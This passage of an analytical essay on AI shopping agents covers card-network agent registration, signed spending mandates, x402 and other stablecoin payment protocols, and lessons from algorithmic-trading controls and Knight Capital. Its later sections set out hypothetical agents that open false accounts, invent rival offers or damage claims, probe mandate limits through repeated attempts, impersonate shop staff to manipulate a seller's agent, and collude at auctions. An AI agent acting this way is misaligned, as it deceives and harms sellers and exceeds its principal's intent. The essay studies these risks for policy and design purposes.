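|---|---|---|---|
| User's credential | The credential provider | Email address, last four card digits, public key of the user's device | About a year |
| User's instructions | The user's device | Limits on the order and the payment, the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Payment, for the network | The agent | Final payment details | About 5 minutes |
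| Order, for the merchant | The agent | Final checkout | About 5 minutes |

The network receives the payment part and the shop receives the order part. As with AP2's mandates, a shared hash links the two, and each company sees only the entries it needs. If the user is present and approves the finished order, there is no third layer. Her device signs the final details, which stay valid for about 15 minutes, and the agent only forwards them.

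Verifiable Intent has much the same limitations as AP2. Software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but brand, color and size are only informational, so a $290 racket in the wrong size would pass. Mastercard leaves dispute resolution outside the specification, although Fourez claims better evidence for disputes as one of its main benefits.

At the basic level of Mastercard's guidance, merchants don't have to do anything about Verifiable Intent. At the most advanced level, where a shop builds a separate interface for agents, Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* includes sample code for a checkout that takes both a payment token and a registered record of intent, then compares the basket with the record before processing the payment. Mastercard labels the code "directional and conceptual", but a shop that built its checkout this way would turn away an agent that had no record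 of intent.

### Trade between machines

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, a newer service for payments that no person would look at, comes closest to making a mandate compulsory. Mastercard (2026) launched it on June 10 with support from more than 30 companies. In one of its examples, someone opening a flower shop tells an agent to build the shop's website within a budget, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting and images from different providers. Some payments in the service may be fractions of a cent.

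According to Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, the business approves the agent's plan by setting a spending limit, and a program on a blockchain records that limit. The agent then pays providers with vouchers. The providers add up their vouchers and submit them for settlement in ordinary currency or *stablecoins*, digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value fixed.

Every agent in Mastercard's service has a credential, and software enforces the limits. This strictness makes sense because nobody will dispute a charge of a tenth of a cent, so the protection has to come before the payment. Mastercard also promises sellers guaranteed settlement. But businesses choose whether to use the service, and Mastercard is still working out common rules with its partners.

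Two pilots extend the idea to larger business payments. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot by Visa and two invoicing companies, BILL and Billtrust. After a buyer approves an invoice, the buyer's agent starts the payment, Billtrust authenticates the agent using the Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL completes the payment.

In the other pilot, the counterparty is also an agent. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan Payments, let an agent from the South Korean card company Hyundai Card manage a euro account in Frankfurt. When the account needs money, Hyundai Card's agent can request a currency exchange. The Kinexys agent verifies the other agent's identity and authority and compares the request with a mandate Hyundai Card has signed. It then carries out the trade, refers it to a person or refuses it.

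This is a clear case of a counterparty that won't deal without a mandate, but an easy one, because a bank and its customer already know each other and can agree on terms in advance. Daly thinks both pilots are far from using agents that choose vendors and negotiate with them.

### Common rules in preparation

A requirement would matter more if the networks shared it. Six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, jointly own EMVCo, the standards body for card payments. On September 1, 2026, EMVCo published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments by the end of the month (EMVCo, 2026).

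The draft deals with ongoing permissions, such as Anna's $600 budget for dog food. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* explains that a purchase can break such a limit even when the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo proposes *Intent Services*, in which payment companies could register the consumer's permission, look it up and track its status. This would supply the shared running total that a signed mandate lacks.

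PYMNTS points out that nobody has to use Intent Services yet. EMVCo says it may later add Know Your Agent (KYA) checks and a standard signal that an agent made a purchase.

The networks are also discussing whether to recognize each other's checks. Ant International (2026), whose Alipay+ service connects digital wallets with 150 million merchants, announced on September 10 that it had begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared KYA framework. The framework would trace each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, certify the agent against common requirements, and monitor its transactions continuously.

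Those requirements are to cover behavior as well as security, which goes beyond a spending mandate, but the announcement doesn't list them. The companies say they will "explore opportunities" to agree on principles, and each network will keep its own process for deciding which agents and payments to accept.

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An option for merchants; agents must register to use it |
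| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registration is a condition for an Agentic Token, but not for a card payment |
| Verifiable Intent | An option, in draft |
| Agent Pay for Machines | Credentials and limits are conditions inside an optional service |
| Visa, BILL and Billtrust | A live pilot in which Billtrust authenticates the agent |
| Kinexys and Hyundai Card | A signed mandate is a condition inside the pilot |
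| EMVCo's Intent Services | A plan, in draft |
| Shared KYA framework | A plan |

None of these makes registration or a mandate a general condition of paying by card. One practical difficulty is that a network can't refuse an unregistered agent it mistakes for a person, and an agent that types in Anna's card number may look much like Anna. EMVCo's proposed signal would help only if someone sent it, and someone trying to avoid the rules would have no reason to. A strict requirement therefore needs either a way to detect agents that don't identify themselves or a check on every buyer that only a person or a registered agent can pass.

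### Too many standards

Rival standards might prevent any requirement from taking hold. Worldpay says in *Agentic commerce needs trust layer no one owns* that the schemes from Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare don't carry over to one another, so merchants must reconcile several lists of approved agents by hand. Worldpay has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells its own scores for agents, but Clinton Allen, who is on the networks' side as chair of EMVCo's task force on agents, also warns of fragmentation.

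Some of the mismatches already appear in Mastercard's merchant guide. It tells merchants to reject any signature that is valid for more than eight minutes, yet its sample request is valid for an hour. Its sample code accepts the two tags that Visa's agents use but not the one that Mastercard's agents use, so a shop that copied the code would turn away the agents that Mastercard had certified.

These errors are fixable, and the broader objection is weaker than the number of protocols suggests. Mastercard lists eight protocols, but most do different jobs, such as connecting an agent to a database or to another agent. To recognize agents, Visa, Mastercard and American Express all build on the same draft internet standard, Web Bot Auth, so a company like Cloudflare can run all three networks' checks for a shop.

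A network also doesn't need its rivals' agreement to set a condition. Shops already accept several card brands, each with its own rules. If Visa required registration for agents' payments, the rule would apply to Visa payments regardless of what Google or Stripe did. Fragmentation does make one universal mandate less likely, and it may force agent developers to register several times.

### What the networks stand to gain

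Registration would also give the networks power over a new market. When Visa launched its protocol, VentureBeat pointed out that the protocol made Visa a gatekeeper for shopping agents. Visa didn't disclose its detailed criteria, how many agents it had approved, how long approval took or whether it charged a fee. A small developer could reasonably fear that the process would favor large companies.

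Merchants may need approval too. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that Visa keeps a directory of verified merchants, and that agents on Visa's infrastructure won't deal with a merchant outside it. Mastercard sells a service, Agent Connect, that gives agents access to merchants' catalogs and shopping carts as well as to payment. If agents depend on such services, the networks will influence both which shops an agent can find and how it pays them.

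The security problem is real, but the networks' commercial interest helps predict what they will do about it. They have good reason to promote registration, but they also earn fees when an unregistered agent buys something with a card. Refusing that payment would cost them the fee and might send the buyer to another way of paying. It would also attract regulators, who were already examining Visa's treatment of debit cards when the protocol came out. Mastercard's advice not to block OpenClaw fits these incentives. As long as unregistered agents bring in more money than their fraud costs, the networks will probably make registration attractive without requiring it.

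## The case that agents will trade without showing a mandate

Skeptics about mandates start with sellers who receive an irreversible payment before they release the goods. These sellers have little reason to ask what the buyer's agent was allowed to do. A shop that takes cards, by contrast, wants evidence of who ordered the goods because the cardholder can get the money back.

Let *q* be the chance that a principal disowns an order and recovers the money, *L* the seller's loss when that happens, and *c* the cost per order of demanding a mandate, including sales lost to agents that have none. Even if a mandate removed the risk entirely, demanding one would pay only when

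*qL > c.*

For a firm that sells database queries at one cent each, *L* is about a cent. Even if every buyer disowned every query, a check would have to cost less than a cent to be worthwhile. Irrevocable payment brings *q* close to zero, so the check would have to cost even less.

### Paying for a single web request

The best-known system of this kind is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. Engineers reserved the web status code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997, but card fees made tiny payments impractical and the code went unused. Instead of cards, x402 uses stablecoins, usually the dollar token USDC, and settles each payment on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers.

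Suppose Anna's agent wants to know whether the Tarn boots leak, and a testing lab sells its results for one cent. The agent has a wallet, meaning software with a private key that controls some USDC. x402's *Facilitator* sets out what happens next:

1. The agent asks the lab's server for the results.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the tokens and blockchains it accepts, and the address to pay.
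3. The agent picks one of these options and signs an authorization to move one cent from its wallet to the lab's address. The authorization includes an expiry time and a nonce, so nobody can use it twice.
4. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached. The server checks it or passes it to a *facilitator*, a company that checks and submits payments for sellers.
5. If the authorization is valid, the server looks up the results. It then has the payment submitted to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
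6. The server sends the results. If the payment has failed, it sends another 402 reply instead.

Settlement takes about a second, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. The lab may look something up and never get paid for it, but it withholds the results until it has the money.

The x402 specification lists six checks on a payment. The signature must come from the paying wallet, the wallet must hold enough money, the amount must cover the price, and the authorization must be within its time window. The details must also match the seller's terms, and a trial run of the transfer must succeed.

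None of these checks concerns Anna. The lab learns that someone with the wallet's key agreed to pay one cent, but not whose agent it is, what she asked for, or whether a thief has the key. Sellers can add a sign-in step and offer discounts to customers they recognize, but a familiar wallet isn't evidence of authority either. (Google's AP2 can use x402 to make payments, so a seller that wants a mandate could have both.)

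The lab's main worry is whether it has been paid. On Solana, one of the blockchains that x402 supports, a dishonest buyer could submit the same payment several times before the first copy was confirmed, and the facilitator might report success each time. The buyer would get several sets of results for one cent. x402's standard software now keeps a record of recent payments for two minutes and rejects duplicates, but sellers who settle payments themselves must build this check. The check requires no information about the buyer's principal.

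### Deposits and restricted tokens

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) works in much the same way. Stripe launched it on March 18, 2026, with Tempo, a blockchain startup Stripe had helped create (Weiss, 2026, *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*). The seller's server issues a payment "challenge", the agent answers with a "credential" showing that it has paid or can pay, and the server returns the goods with a receipt. According to Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)*, the protocol supports stablecoins and, through Stripe, cards.

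MPP also has sessions for agents that buy repeatedly from one seller. The agent might deposit $10 on Tempo's blockchain and sign a voucher with each request. At the end, the seller submits the last voucher to collect what the agent owes, and the agent gets the rest of the deposit back. The seller can rely on the deposit, so it doesn't need to know who is behind the agent.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is for ordinary shopping. The merchant keeps control of the checkout and receives a payment token restricted by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). If Anna's agent buys the Tarn for $148, the token could be limited to $148 at this shop and to this checkout.

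This is scoped authority, but the token doesn't describe what Anna wanted, so an ACP shop, unlike an AP2 shop, has no signed list of acceptable boots to compare with the order.

ACP runs on merchants' existing payment systems, so a card purchase through it can still end in a chargeback. Merchants that accept ACP purchases take this familiar risk because they want the sale. This also supports the skeptics, but only as long as merchants can afford the disputes.

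### How much agents really buy this way

By September 2026, x402 had handled more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). On Base, Coinbase's blockchain and the busiest for x402, 87 percent of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The largest category was access to AI models, followed by data and search. Answering one question might cost two cents.

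The number of payments is a poor measure of trade. Facilitators often pay the blockchain's fees, so making a payment can cost almost nothing, and services that complete many payments rise in public rankings. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined all 136.7 million x402 payments they could identify on Base over 280 days and traced where the wallets' money came from and where it went.

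They found that 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet was paying itself or the money provably never left a closed loop. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 percent of the money to the wallets' original funder. Some of these internal payments could be a company's bookkeeping for real customers, but they aren't trade between independent parties.

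Only 15 percent of the payments, worth $12.8 million, went to someone outside the payer's group, and just $187,861 of that demonstrably reached a service listed in x402's main catalog. Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine trade on Base was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure counts all payments within groups as genuine.

The largest sustained fall in payments began on January 1, 2026, when the main facilitator introduced a fee of a fraction of a cent per payment. A large group of wallets was shutting down in the same month, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. Still, because payments fell so much after such a small fee was introduced, many customers probably had little interest in what they were buying.

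| Source and what it counts | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FintecDaily, all x402 payments | To September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Ling and colleagues, all on Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, outside the payer's group | Same | 20.5 million | $12.8 million |
| Visa and Artemis, without known artificial traffic | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

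Visa and the data firm Artemis counted payments across several blockchains and removed the artificial and test payments they could identify, but their count probably still includes much of what Ling and colleagues would call internal. Visa's totals work out to an average payment of about 14 cents for x402, so its description of the average as a fraction of a cent can't be right. The average for MPP is about 22 cents, based on only $25,000 of payments in its first few weeks. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a later Visa and Artemis figure of $19 million for x402's adjusted total, with roughly 4,000 wallets responsible for 90 percent of it.

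Larger figures also circulate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks like any other signed USDC transfer on the blockchain, so simple counts include transfers that have nothing to do with agents. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that 88 percent of the $2.6 billion moved in August went through one program for moving USDC between blockchains. Two repetitive loops made up 83 percent of the payments small enough to look like an agent's, leaving about 2.2 million such payments a month.

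Some of this remaining trade looks real. About 1,300 sellers on Base took ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still selling in August. But the sums are tiny. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* put x402's volume for May 2026 at $1.19 million. Muse purchases average over $200, so fewer than 6,000 of them would match that volume.

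So software already buys from strangers without showing a mandate, though not very much. These sellers chose a system that doesn't require one, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a shoe shop would do.

### Limits that the seller never sees

Anna may want to limit her agent even if no seller cares. The simplest way is to put only $5 in its wallet. She can also keep the money in a *smart account*, a blockchain program that releases funds only under rules she sets, and give the agent a temporary key with narrower powers. Nevermined's *x402 Smart Accounts Extension* is one such design. In MPP, the agent's own software can set a maximum deposit for a session.

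Somebody has to keep a running total here too, because each standard x402 authorization covers only one transfer of a fixed amount. An agent stuck in a loop can sign 10,000 of them at a cent apiece and spend $100. If it spread the purchases across sellers, none of them would notice anything wrong. x402 leaves spending limits to whoever builds the wallet.

Some wallets require the owner to approve each payment, but CryptoSlate points out that approving a tiny payment can cost more than the payment itself. Owners therefore have good reason to replace approvals with caps. They also have good reason to set caps because the payments are irrevocable, so Anna can't call her bank to recover money the agent has wasted.

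The lab receives the same signed transfer whether Anna's wallet has a $5 cap or no cap. Wallet limits could therefore become nearly universal without any trading partner demanding them, so their popularity wouldn't be evidence that trading partners require proof.

### When the seller has to ask again

Refunds are the obvious difficulty with irrevocable payment. Coinbase says a buyer can get money back only if the seller sends a new transfer, and MPP's *Refunds* says much the same about one-time payments. MPP advises sellers to return the money to the address that paid. This hardly matters for a one-cent query, but a shop refunding a $148 pair of boots may be sending Anna's money to a wallet that her agent controls or no longer uses, so it would help the shop to know who the agent's principal is.

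Shops can take irrevocable payment for boots too. Shopify tells its merchants that customers "can't open disputes on orders paid for using USDC", according to Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks*. The skeptics' argument therefore extends to ordinary goods, but irrevocable payment moves the risk to the buyer. Anna would probably rather pay by card unless the shop gave her a discount or she already trusted it. The seller can stop worrying about whether Anna's agent had authority only if she agrees to give up her right to dispute the payment.

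One compromise is *escrow*, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the buyer has had a chance to object. Bitquery found an escrow checkout on Base that completed about 168,000 payments in August and refunded 70. Bitquery infers that buyers were satisfied, though some may have had no way to insist on a refund.

Agents that hire other agents may also want escrow. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million for trades that agents made without escrow or verification on one platform, Virtuals. The people who published the figure were proposing an escrow standard, which would protect a buyer from bad work but wouldn't show a seller what the buyer's agent was allowed to spend.

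The law requires some sellers to check who is buying. A wine shop has to know that its customer is old enough, and a business may have to check that it isn't dealing with someone under sanctions. Coinbase expects companies that need customer checks to run private facilitators. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Proof, an identity company, has a protocol called x401 that lets a website require an agent's identity, tied to a person's government ID and biometric signature. But these checks mostly concern identity. A mandate for $150 of wine doesn't show that Anna is an adult, so these laws could make identity checks common without making mandates common.

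An agent's authority matters directly when a supplier sells on credit. If the supplier ships goods today with an invoice due in 30 days, and the buyer's firm later disowns the order, the supplier may never be paid. A deposit would remove the problem, but firms buy on credit because they don't want to pay in advance.

Large orders are risky for the supplier even after the buyer has paid. Suppose Acme's agent sends a supplier $50,000 in USDC without authority. The blockchain won't reverse the transfer, but Acme might sue for the money, and the supplier would then want evidence that it had good reason to trust the agent. If the supplier has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the money, *qL* is $50, enough to pay for a fairly careful check.

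The skeptics' case is therefore strongest for small digital purchases that the buyer pays for on delivery, such as database queries, searches and AI model calls. Mandates would add cost there, and the seller has almost no risk to guard against. The case also holds for some ordinary shopping, where the customer accepts an irrevocable payment or the shop would rather risk a chargeback than lose the order. If an agent works inside Anna's own browser, the shop may have no reason to ask for a mandate. The case is weak for trade on credit and for orders large enough to be worth a lawsuit, because a supplier would want proof of authority from a human buyer too.

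## The case that mandates limit payments but not the agents behind them

A supplier that insists on proof of authority and gets it learns what the buyer's agent may spend, but very little about how the agent decides what to do. Mandates could therefore become common, even compulsory, without favoring bounded agents, because a flexible maximizer can carry a mandate just as easily and will seldom have a reason to break it.

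### Why both kinds of agent pass

Let *M* be the set of purchases that Anna's mandate permits. If other people's software reliably enforces the mandate, an agent gains nothing by choosing a purchase outside *M*. A maximizer therefore looks for the best purchase in *M* that it can get by any means, while a bounded agent looks for the best one it can get without doing anything it has ruled out. Both purchases are in *M*, so the software accepts both.

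For example, the order for Anna's boots relied on a false account, but her mandate had no term about how the agent got the discount. AP2's checks have to work even if the agent is an attacker. That makes them good limits, but it also means their results provide little evidence about the agent.

A mandate requirement doesn't give Anna a new reason to choose a bounded agent either. Every purchase open to the bounded agent is also open to the maximizer, so by the measure of Anna's goal,

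*best purchase in M by any means ≥ best purchase in M without forbidden acts.*

(This ignores bargaining, where limits can change the price an agent is offered.) Mandates could even make people more willing to use maximizers. Anna might have avoided them because she was afraid one would overspend, but she can stop worrying about that once her wallet enforces the $150 limit.

### What a passed check tells a seller

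Suppose a shop believes that 30 percent of the agents it meets are maximizers and the rest are bounded. An agent arrives with a mandate, and its order passes. Bayes' rule gives the shop's new estimate:

*P(maximizer | pass) = 0.3 × P(pass | maximizer) ÷ [0.3 × P(pass | maximizer) + 0.7 × P(pass | bounded)]*

If both kinds always pass, this is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7), still 30 percent. It is also 30 percent if both kinds pass 95 percent of the time, because only the ratio between the two pass rates matters.

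If maximizers pass 90 percent of the time and bounded agents 99 percent, a pass lowers the estimated probability that an agent is a maximizer only slightly, to 28 percent. A refusal raises it to 81 percent, because maximizers are ten times as likely to be refused.

That second figure depends on bounded agents making few honest mistakes. An agent that forgets to add the delivery charge can exceed Anna's limit without meaning to. If bounded agents made such mistakes 8 percent of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate only to 35 percent.

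### When the two would come apart

A maximizer has a reason to try an order outside the mandate if the checker might make a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the order slips through, *g* the gain over the best permitted order, and *k* the cost of a refusal. The attempt is worthwhile when

*pg > (1 − p)k.*

If exceeding its authority would gain $10 and has a 1 percent chance of success, the maximizer will try whenever a refusal costs less than about ten cents. A refusal under AP2 can cost that little, since the agent can try another order. A bounded agent that has ruled out exceeding its authority won't try even if a refusal costs nothing.

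Repeated attempts would eventually reveal the maximizer. At the pass rates of 90 and 99 percent, and assuming each order is independent, twenty orders without a refusal would lower the shop's estimate that the agent is a maximizer from 30 percent to 6. But the shop may never see this record, because the wallet company checks the budget and the shop sees at most an abandoned checkout. The wallet company is much better placed to notice an agent that keeps testing its limits.

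A penalty for refused orders would make the mandate a better limit by discouraging these attempts. But like a shop's vigilance about duplicate accounts, it would also make the mandate a worse test, because the two kinds of agent would be harder to tell apart.

Another difference could appear when one operator holds many mandates. Suppose a shop releases 200 pairs of a limited-edition boot and allows one pair per customer. A reseller recruits 50 people, obtains a valid mandate from each, and sends 50 agents. Each order is for one pair at an acceptable price, so all 50 pass. An agent that had ruled out evading sellers' purchase limits would refuse to take part, but the shop can discover the evasion only if somebody compares the orders and traces them to the same operator. Identity checks would help more here than more detailed mandates.

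Some conduct never reaches the checker. An agent might tell the shop that a rival has offered the Tarn for $130 when no rival has, or report damage to boots that arrived in perfect condition. The shop might discover either lie from its own records or by asking questions, but not from the mandate, which would be the same whether or not the agent lied.

### When tighter control moves the problem

Tight control of an AI agent's payments could make its unmeasured conduct worse. Economists have studied a similar problem in jobs that managers can measure only in part. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such pay worry that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

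Their model of a home-renovation contract shows how this happens. The contractor divides attention between care, *t₁*, which the owner can't measure, and finishing on time, *t₂*, which the owner can. The burden on the contractor depends only on the total, *t₁ + t₂*. The job is worthless to the owner if the contractor takes no care. The owner pays a fixed sum plus a rate *α* for measured timeliness.

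If *α* is above zero, the contractor earns more for time spent on timeliness but nothing for time spent on care. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, so the contractor puts everything into timeliness and the owner gets a job that is on time but worthless. The best contract sets *α* at zero and pays a fixed wage. This works under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and are then willing to divide their time as the owner asks.

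Applying the model to shopping agents requires some caution, because a mandate blocks payments but doesn't reward anything, and being honest with a shop doesn't take up an agent's time the way careful carpentry takes up a builder's. The closest parallel is in training. If a developer scores an agent on the price it pays and the share of its orders that pass, the agent has a reason to improve at both but no reason to treat sellers well.

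A maximizer can also change its behavior without further training. Suppose it values overspending on the best boots at 10, opening a false account at 8, and buying honestly at 6. It will overspend unless a mandate makes that impossible, in which case it will open the false account. The mandate then protects Anna but leaves the shop worse off. A bounded agent that had ruled out both overspending and false accounts would buy honestly with or without the mandate.

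Another part of the same paper gives some support to bounded agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can't measure performance well enough to reward it can ban tempting activities instead. They mention offices that forbid personal phone calls, a rule that is easier to enforce than one limiting calls to 2 percent of working hours. In their model, it can even make sense to ban the more valuable of two outside activities, because that activity would take up too much of the worker's time.

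A developer who can't measure an agent's honesty might similarly forbid it to open accounts, even though some accounts would be harmless. That reasoning is a good argument for building bounded agents, but it applies to people who control the agent. A shop that wants the same ban has to persuade the developer to impose it or find a way to detect violations.

### Limits on trading programs

Automated securities trading offers a real-world test because the programs are built to make a profit, they trade with strangers at high speed, and regulators have required limits on them for more than a decade.

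The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on total credit or capital. It must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong and orders that look like duplicates.

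The broker has to manage these controls itself and cannot substitute a customer's promise that its program is careful. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, criticizes firms that let an exchange set their financial thresholds without the firm's involvement.

The European Union has more detailed rules. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), a trading firm must set limits on prices, order values, positions and the number of markets before it starts using an algorithm. The firm's systems must block orders that are unusually large or outside a price range. They must also count how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, switch it off until a designated person turns it back on.

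Exchanges apply a second set of limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to cap the number of orders each member can send per second, reject orders that breach price or size limits, and be able to cancel a member's outstanding orders in an emergency.

These rules limit trading programs without requiring them to give up seeking profit. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing on the rules in February. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing defines a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", such as arbitrage. ESMA also observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

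Trading programs are an imperfect comparison. Most follow a narrow strategy, and their owners may have written prohibitions into the code, so few are pure maximizers. No one knows which programs firms would have built without the rules, either. But if external limits strongly favored programs with restraint of their own, some sign of it should have appeared in more than ten years of trading. The rules are also still written on the assumption that a program will pursue its objective until something stops it.

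### Questions about behavior in the trading rules

The EU rules require firms to check more than numerical limits, which counts against the view that counterparties care only about limits. A firm that lets clients trade through its systems must look into their strategies and past trading behavior before accepting them. The European Commission says the firm should know enough about a client's "intentions, capabilities, financial resources and trustworthiness". The firm must also monitor clients' orders for signs of market manipulation. It has a strong reason to examine how clients and their programs behave, because it remains responsible for what clients do under its trading code.

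A client that gives good answers is still subject to the limits. The provider's controls must be separate from the client's own, and every order has to pass through them, however restrained the client's algorithm is. The client might get higher limits, since the provider bases them partly on its review of the client. That would be an advantage for bounded programs, though the rules don't say how large it should be.

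Before a member of an exchange uses a new algorithm, the algorithm must pass a *conformance test*, which checks that it can place, change and cancel orders correctly and can cope with a lost data feed. The test covers only these basic functions, so an algorithm that trades ruthlessly could still pass.

The member must also certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid causing disorderly trading, and explain how it did so. The exchange has to offer a place to run such tests, but members don't have to use it for this purpose, and the European Commission's rules don't require the exchange to validate the method or the result. An exchange can therefore rely on the member's certification of how the algorithm behaves, while it enforces price and size limits itself.

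### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-known failure of these controls happened at Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, less than two years after the SEC adopted its rule. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Part of its system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it went wrong.

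Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

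When the market opened, the eighth server started Power Peg, which could no longer stop on its own. It generated more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. While searching for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Its main risk monitor depended on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits. A budget in a mandate would fail the same way if nobody kept a running total or if the checker couldn't stop a payment.

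The Knight episode is useful for comparing limits inside a program with limits outside it. The missing counter was an internal limit, and it disappeared during a routine change without any outsider being able to tell. The $2 million cap was outside the program but could not constrain it. The episode is not evidence of how maximizers behave, because Knight's program wasn't probing its limits or pursuing profit by forbidden means.

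The SEC responded by demanding better external controls. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, whether its firm-wide capital limits automatically blocked orders. A payment network that learned from Knight would probably ask for spending limits that automatically block payments before it asked for better-behaved agents.

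### Whether costly refusals could change the agents

Mandates might still favor bounded agents indirectly, by changing how developers train them. A refused order can mean that concert tickets sell out, the user loses patience, or a wallet company becomes wary of an agent it often has to refuse. Developers therefore have a reason to train agents to stay well inside their limits, and the agents might carry this restraint over to situations where nobody is checking.

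The first half of this reply is plausible but doesn't require a bounded agent. Suppose a refusal costs $5 and a successful attempt would gain $10. By the earlier formula, a maximizer will try a doubtful order only if the order's chance of passing is above one in three. If the maximizer doesn't know the exact delivery charge, it may choose a cheaper pair to avoid a refusal. It would look cautious, but it would stop acting this way if refusals cost nothing.

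It is unclear whether training teaches agents to respect limits in general or only which acts lead to refusals. An agent that learned to respect limits might also follow a shop's rule of one discount per customer, but both kinds of agent would have excellent records with mandates.

An experiment could tell these outcomes apart. A developer could train two copies of the same model, penalizing only one when the checker refuses a purchase, and give both a series of purchases to make with the checker visibly switched off. If the penalized copy still kept to the budget and also opened fewer false accounts than the other, that would support the reply. Varying the penalty would help too, since a maximizer should move closer to the limit as the penalty shrinks, while a bounded agent should keep ruling out the same acts.

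Regulators' early thinking about AI in finance still relies heavily on controls outside the agent. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA suggests that firms may need to track autonomous agents' actions and restrict their access to systems. ESMA addresses the agent itself more directly by saying that trading algorithms should be explainable, though CMS notes that this may be difficult for many AI tools.

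ESMA also wants trading firms to collect statistics on how often their controls block an order. Wallet companies could likewise record how often mandates block a payment. Fewer refusals over time would show only that agents had learned to pass the checks. If shops also found fewer false accounts and invented damage claims from the same agents, and had not become worse at catching them, that would be much better evidence that mandates had changed how the agents behave.

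## The case that sellers will ask for guarantees about behavior

A shop that has lost money to agents with valid mandates has reason to ask how the next agent will behave. People who expect behavioral guarantees to spread argue that identity and spending limits leave out much of what makes a customer good or bad to deal with. They expect sellers to eventually refuse agents whose conduct nobody vouches for, or to offer them worse terms.

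Shops put up with some misbehavior from human buyers, but an agent's misbehavior can spread more widely because many people use copies of the same agent. If one copy gets a discount by making a false claim about a rival's price, and the developer's training rewards that success, millions of users' agents could soon be making the same claim.

### Conduct that a mandate can't spell out

Like an invented rival offer, several other kinds of harmful conduct depend on facts that the order doesn't contain.

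Suppose Acme's procurement agent tells a supplier that Acme will need 10,000 units next year, and so gets a volume discount on the 500 it orders today. The price and quantity are within the agent's mandate, but whether the agent lied depends on Acme's plans. Acme could add "make no false statements" to the mandate, but no fixed rule can test whether the agent complied, and the two sides may disagree about which statements the ban covers. For example, many human negotiators think it fair to say "$140 is the most I can pay" when it isn't.

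A buyer's agent can also manipulate the seller's agent. If a shop lets a language model negotiate, Anna's agent might pose as an employee testing the staff discount. If the shop's agent is deceived and signs an order for $90, every later check passes, because the shop did sign that price.

Some harm comes from orders that never lead to a payment. An agent planning a trip might reserve twenty refundable hotel rooms, wait for prices to change, and cancel nineteen. Anna's budget limits only payments, so free reservations don't use it up.

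Collusion is harder to detect, because ten firms' agents at an auction could agree not to bid against one another while keeping each bid within its own firm's limit. An agent might also misuse what it learns, for example by showing one supplier's confidential price to a competitor to get a lower one.

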